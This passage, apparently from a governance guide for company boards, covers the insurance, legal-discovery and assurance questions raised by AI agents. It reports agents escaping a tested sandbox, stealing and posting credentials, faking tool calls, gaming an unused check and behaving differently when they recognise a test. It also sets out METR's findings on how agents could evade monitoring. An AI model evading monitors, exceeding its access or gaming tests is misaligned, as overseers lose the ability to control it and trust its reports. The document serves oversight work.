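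Insurers have mostly clarified their cyber policies rather than excluded AI from them. QBE told Reuters that if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the resulting losses. But according to Life Insurance International, documents seen by the *Financial Times* show that two insurers would limit payouts for specified AI losses to about 10% of the policy's value. Beazley said its version was still in development and not in any active policy, while QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks. Under such a limit, the invoicing company could collect about $500,000 from a $5 million policy towards the supplier's $900,000.

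### The new exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The first removes cover for all of these harms. The second removes it only for defamation and the harms grouped with it, and the third removes it for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

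The third form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), has a broad definition that covers any trained model that can create "content or responses", including code. Every agent built on a language model would qualify. The form excludes harm "arising out of" such a model, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. If an agent writes faulty code, an engineer approves it and a machine later injures someone, the insurer and the policyholder could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

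The exclusions may change little for a break-in at a supplier. Standard general liability forms already state that electronic data is not tangible property, so they would not have covered stolen or deleted records. The exclusions matter more to a company whose agents control equipment or publish text.

It is not clear how many policies contain AI exclusions. An insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use exclusion forms, but can't yet tell how widely insurers will adopt them.

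### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers sell separate AI cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists policies from Munich Re and several startups, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. But Carrier Management says the cover from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL is aimed at models that underperform, produce false output or infringe copyright. Such a policy may not pay when a capable agent breaks into the wrong company's systems, so buyers should look for wording on unauthorised actions by agents.

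A company also has to describe its controls accurately when it applies for insurance. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* lists least privilege and checks made before an agent acts among the controls insurers are watching. Far more companies in the EMA survey were confident in their access limits than applied least privilege, so a confident answer on an application form could be wrong, and the company can lose its cover as a result. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor logins.

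Chubb suggests asking the broker to show how each policy would apply to the same incident. The invoicing company could ask about two incidents, the supplier break-in and the accidental deletion of its own database, because different clauses are likely to determine coverage for each.

### Must the company hand over the agent's reasoning?

The Cloud Security Alliance says its post-mortem leaves questions of liability and legal discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's records, unresolved. Under the settled American rule, a party can demand relevant records, including electronic ones, if the effort is proportionate. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in copyright cases. An agent's stored logs and reasoning would be hard to keep out of a lawsuit about what the agent did.

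Some of the reasoning may exist only on the provider's systems. The invoicing company can't hand over text it never received, so the supplier might have to demand it from the provider, which could object that the text contains trade secrets.

After an attack, companies often ask their lawyers to commission an investigation, hoping to keep the findings confidential. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to disclose such a report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. If a company routinely has AI agents analyse its incidents, the same argument could apply to their findings.

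Courts will also have to decide what an agent's reasoning proves. LASST's complaint quotes reasoning in which agents called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical". This looks damaging, but it is evidence about the agents, and the plaintiff must still connect it to what OpenAI's staff knew. The faked tool calls in some transcripts make the records less reliable. Reasoning that a monitor flagged and an employee then read would be much stronger evidence against the company.

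Keeping fewer records is risky once a company has reason to expect a lawsuit, because American courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence. Under the EU directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce.

Records can also help the company. Cohen and colleagues advise documenting each decision to relax a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a company can use a careful risk assessment to answer a charge of recklessness. But the same assessment could also show that staff understood a danger and accepted it. The invoicing company should still keep the records, since without them it would have trouble proving that it never told the agent to enter the supplier's system. It should also ask now how long its provider stores the agent's reasoning, because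 the supplier's first letter may arrive months after the break-in.

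## How can a board tell whether the defences hold?

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had "tested and validated". A director who had asked beforehand whether the sandbox was secure would presumably have heard yes from someone who believed it. To judge such an answer, a board has to ask what kind of evidence supports it.

### From a policy to an outside investigation

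This table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest, based on how hard it would be for a company with poor defences to produce.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy | Management has chosen a rule | Anyone follows the rule |
| A completed questionnaire | What the person answering believes | The belief is correct |
| A control shown once | The control worked that day, against that attempt | It still works, or would stop a different attempt |
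| A timed drill | Staff can stop an agent, and how long they take | Anyone would notice a real agent going wrong |
| Repeated attacks by an independent team | Which routes the team found, and whether the repairs closed them | No other route exists |
| An outside investigation | What happened in a real incident, and whether management's account is right | The defences would stop the next one |

Questionnaires deserve particular suspicion because their answers look like data. In the EMA survey, most of the confident answers about access limits were probably sincere, but few of the companies applied least privilege.

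OpenAI's sandbox shows that a control can pass a test and still have weaknesses. Even a careful test could not have covered flaws in the package service that nobody yet knew about.

An outside investigation gives a board the strongest evidence because management has the least control over the result. But such an investigation usually follows an incident, so a board that wants to prevent incidents has to rely mainly on drills and test attacks.

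### How much can an agent do before it stops?

A board can turn the result of a drill into a rough measure of exposure:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face was busiest on 11 July, when the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, according to noze. That is about 5.3 a minute, so stopping them within 30 minutes would have limited them to about 160. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. By then they had finished the campaign, which totalled about 17,600 recorded actions in the summary that Schneier reproduces. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

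The formula weights all actions equally, although some are more harmful than others. In OpenAI's timeline, agents got the first secrets from a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 and posted live credentials on their message board at 05:04. Stopping the agents 30 minutes after they got the first secrets would have been four minutes too late to prevent that post, but about 11 hours before they ran their own commands on a worker.

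The result also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, which gives at least three possible figures for the same incident:

| Clock starts when | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt package service | 11 days 17 hours |
| Agents get the first secrets from Hugging Face | 8 days 13 hours |
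| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises the alert | 5 hours 34 minutes |

A perfect shutdown button would have saved OpenAI only the time after the alert, about five and a half hours of the more than eight days since the first secrets, or less than 3%. A drill that begins with an alert therefore leaves out the longest delay by far in this case. It is better to have a harmless practice agent break a rule without warning the on-call staff, and to time everything from that first action.

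At the invoicing company, the acceptable time to stop depends on what the maintenance agent can do. With its reduced access, the agent can restart one server twice an hour, so it could cause at most two short interruptions if stopping it took 30 minutes. The original cloud key let it delete the live product in one action, so no realistic time to stop would have been short enough.

### How many clean tests are enough?

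Suppose the CISO tells the board that the maintenance agent has completed 20 tests without an out-of-scope action. In AISI's July test, agents acted out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the maintenance agent misbehaved as often, the chance of 20 clean tests would be

(1 − 0.082)^20 ≈ 18%.

An agent with a serious problem would therefore pass almost one time in five. After 35 clean tests, that chance falls to almost exactly 5%, a common threshold in statistics, and after 36 it is below 5%.

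This calculation assumes that every run has the same failure rate, that the runs are independent and that the tests are realistic. The first assumption does not hold for AISI's results, because the failure rate differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Chance of 20 clean tests at that rate | Clean tests needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 10 of 122 | 18% | 36 |
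| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 56% | 104 |

The safer the model, the more tests it takes to find its remaining faults. The other five models had no out-of-scope runs out of 44, but their true rate may not be zero. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Those 44 runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly 7%, and the CISO's 20 tests rule out only rates above 15%.

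The runs were not independent either, because later agents at AISI found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. At the invoicing company, 20 tests with the same ticket about slow invoices might reveal little more than a single test. The testers should vary the tickets and clear the agent's notes between most runs, but keep the notes in some, because agents in real use come across things other agents have left behind.

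AISI's test was also a hard hacking challenge with open internet access, so its failure rate can't be used as an estimate for a support agent. The maintenance agent's rate is presumably much lower, which makes it harder to measure. Showing that it fails on fewer than one ticket in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. At 20 tickets a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 could still mean up to about seven failures a year. Testing also has to start again when the provider replaces the model.

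Repeated tests are good at finding common faults, but a company can't run enough of them to rule out a rare disaster. To rule one out, the board needs evidence that the limits on the agent would hold even if it tried to get past them.

### Using agents to attack the defences

OpenAI plans to get this evidence by having its own models attack its research environments to find weaknesses, and it wants this "agentic red teaming" to become continuous. The tests are meant to cover supporting services and network settings as well as individual systems, which matters because the agents got out through a supporting service.

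The invoicing company could do something similar on a small scale. It would build an isolated copy of the maintenance agent's environment and put a harmless marker file somewhere the agent should not be able to reach. It would then give an attack agent the maintenance agent's tools and credentials and instruct it to retrieve the file. If the attack agent succeeded, engineers would close the route it used and run the attack again. They would repeat the test whenever the model, the credentials or the network changed.

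OpenAI is also adding automated probers, which regularly check whether controls work as intended. For the maintenance agent, a prober could be a short script that tries to connect to a forbidden address every hour and raises an alarm if it succeeds. The script needs few resources and quickly detects when someone has switched off a firewall rule by mistake. An attack agent needs more resources, but it can find a route that nobody thought to check.

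A report that the attack agent failed is weak evidence that the defences hold unless it also describes how extensive the attack was. At OpenAI, agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to find the message board. A boundary that holds for ten minutes may not hold for a week, so the report should give directors the time spent, the model used and the access the agent started with.

This testing is itself dangerous, since the attacks on outsiders in July all came from agents taking hacking tests. The copy must have no route to the internet or the live systems, and someone has to watch the test as it runs. A company that can't arrange this should hire a specialist firm.

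OpenAI has not yet shown how well its approach works. In August it was still running its first assessments through its existing red teams and developing the continuous version. A company that attacks its own defences decides what to attack and when to stop, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

In a pilot exercise, METR tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the testers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their restrictions and do anything the user running them could do. The article does not report that any agent had done these things.

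The testers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad actions it sees but sees only 75% of the traffic, it catches about 68% overall, assuming bad actions are spread evenly across the traffic. If agents can choose to act in the unmonitored part, it will catch fewer. A board that hears only the 90% figure will greatly overestimate the share of bad actions the monitor catches.

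OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. A board in this position has strong evidence that the flaws existed, but it has only management's word that they are fixed until someone outside the company repeats the attack.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. This matters less when the tester has told the agent to attack, because that test measures whether it can escape, although the agent might still hold back on purpose. Recognising the test matters much more when the tester wants to know whether the agent would break the rules during ordinary work.

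OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its trainers or testers will score it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing this when they tried to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never switched on. A model that does this might also behave well in a safety test because it expects to be scored. But a model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse, as some Claude models did when they took harmful actions after deciding that they were in a simulation.

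If an agent misbehaved in 8.2% of real tasks, but recognised 60% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only about 3.3% of tests. Its chance of passing 35 tests in a row would be 31%, compared with 5% if it recognised none, and it would take about 90 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%. The 60% is invented, and the true figure is hard to find because an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.

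The invoicing company can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by using old tickets, with their typing errors and irrelevant attachments. It can then mix these into a normal day's work in the isolated copy. If the provider shares the agent's reasoning, the testers should report separately on the runs in which the agent mentioned a test. They can also compare the test results with the live logs. If the agent tries a forbidden action in one live ticket in 500 but never in 3,000 tests, the tests are probably unrealistic.

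### What independence requires

An investigator can be independent in some ways but not others. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their study of its agents, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR can afford to work without a fee because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

Besides money, concern about future access may also put pressure on investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A consultant hoping for another contract is in a similar position but may be less open about it.

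OpenAI also set most of the limits on the investigation. It first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including one the company had asked for. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its repairs would help.

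The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit they received nearly 1,200, from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. To check whether many transcripts were still missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

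An auditor at the invoicing company could run the same check by picking 100 of the maintenance agent's actions from the cloud provider's records and looking for each one in the company's own log. If all 100 are there, the log probably misses less than 3% of the agent's actions.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The work at OpenAI fell well short of the proposal:

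| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
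| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Experiments that remove training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Critics online called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected to calling the study independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the American agency that investigates air crashes.

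The complaint about scope is fair, so the study can't reassure anyone about OpenAI's present defences. The complaint about redaction is weaker. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, but the investigators were free to say publicly whether the redactions had removed anything important. They also published an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. Hugging Face could only infer those motives in its report, and OpenAI's report, as Forlini points out, omits the prompt the company gave its agents.

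Giving investigators deeper access also creates a risk, because they may hold secrets that an attacker wants. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. One way to limit the risk is for investigators to work on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI.

An ordinary company can't investigate how its provider trained the model, so it can't find the root cause in METR's sense. It can still have someone investigate its own part, such as why the agent held a certain key and why nobody noticed the agent using it. The audit committee should choose the investigator, and the investigator should choose which dates and records to examine. Management may correct factual errors but should not be able to remove findings before the committee reads them.

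The investigator also needs records of the agent's setup and actions, which companies have to start collecting before an incident. The research firm Forrester recommends recording the model, prompt, goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions, network paths and outside effects.

### Ten questions for the board

The invoicing company's audit committee could ask the CISO these questions about the maintenance agent. The committee should look at some of the records itself instead of relying on a summary. "We don't know yet" is an acceptable first answer if the CISO gives a date by which they expect to know.

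| Question | Evidence that would answer it | An answer that should worry the board |
|---|---|---|
| Do we know about every agent we run? | The register, and the results of the latest search for unlisted agents | "Staff have to register them" |
| What is the worst thing the maintenance agent could do today? | Its permissions, copied from the live cloud account, and a failed attempt to delete a test server with its credential | A description of what the agent is for |
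| Can it reach systems it shouldn't? | Last night's refused connections, including attempts through the package service and the build server | "The firewall blocks that" |
| How long would it take us to stop it? | Times from the last three unannounced drills, one of them at a weekend, measured from the first forbidden action | A time measured from the alert |
| How much of its activity do we monitor? | An auditor's attempt to find 100 random cloud actions in the monitor's log | The monitor's accuracy, without its coverage |
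| Who last attacked our defences, and what got through? | The outside team's own report, with the hours spent, and a repeat attack on each repair | "They found nothing serious", with no account of what they tried |
| How many different tests has it passed since the model last changed? | The number of tests, the variety of tickets and the date of the change | A total that includes the old model |
| Does it behave the same way in tests and in real work? | Rates of blocked actions in tests and in live tickets, side by side | Perfect tests but regular blocks in live work |
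| What has gone wrong since we last met? | The incident log, including near misses, and an auditor's sample of dismissed alerts | "Nothing", from a company that doesn't check dismissed alerts |
| If it broke into a supplier's system tonight, could an outsider work out what happened? | A rehearsal in which someone who didn't build the agent reconstructs one ticket from the records, and a signed agreement with an investigator | "Our engineers would look into it" |
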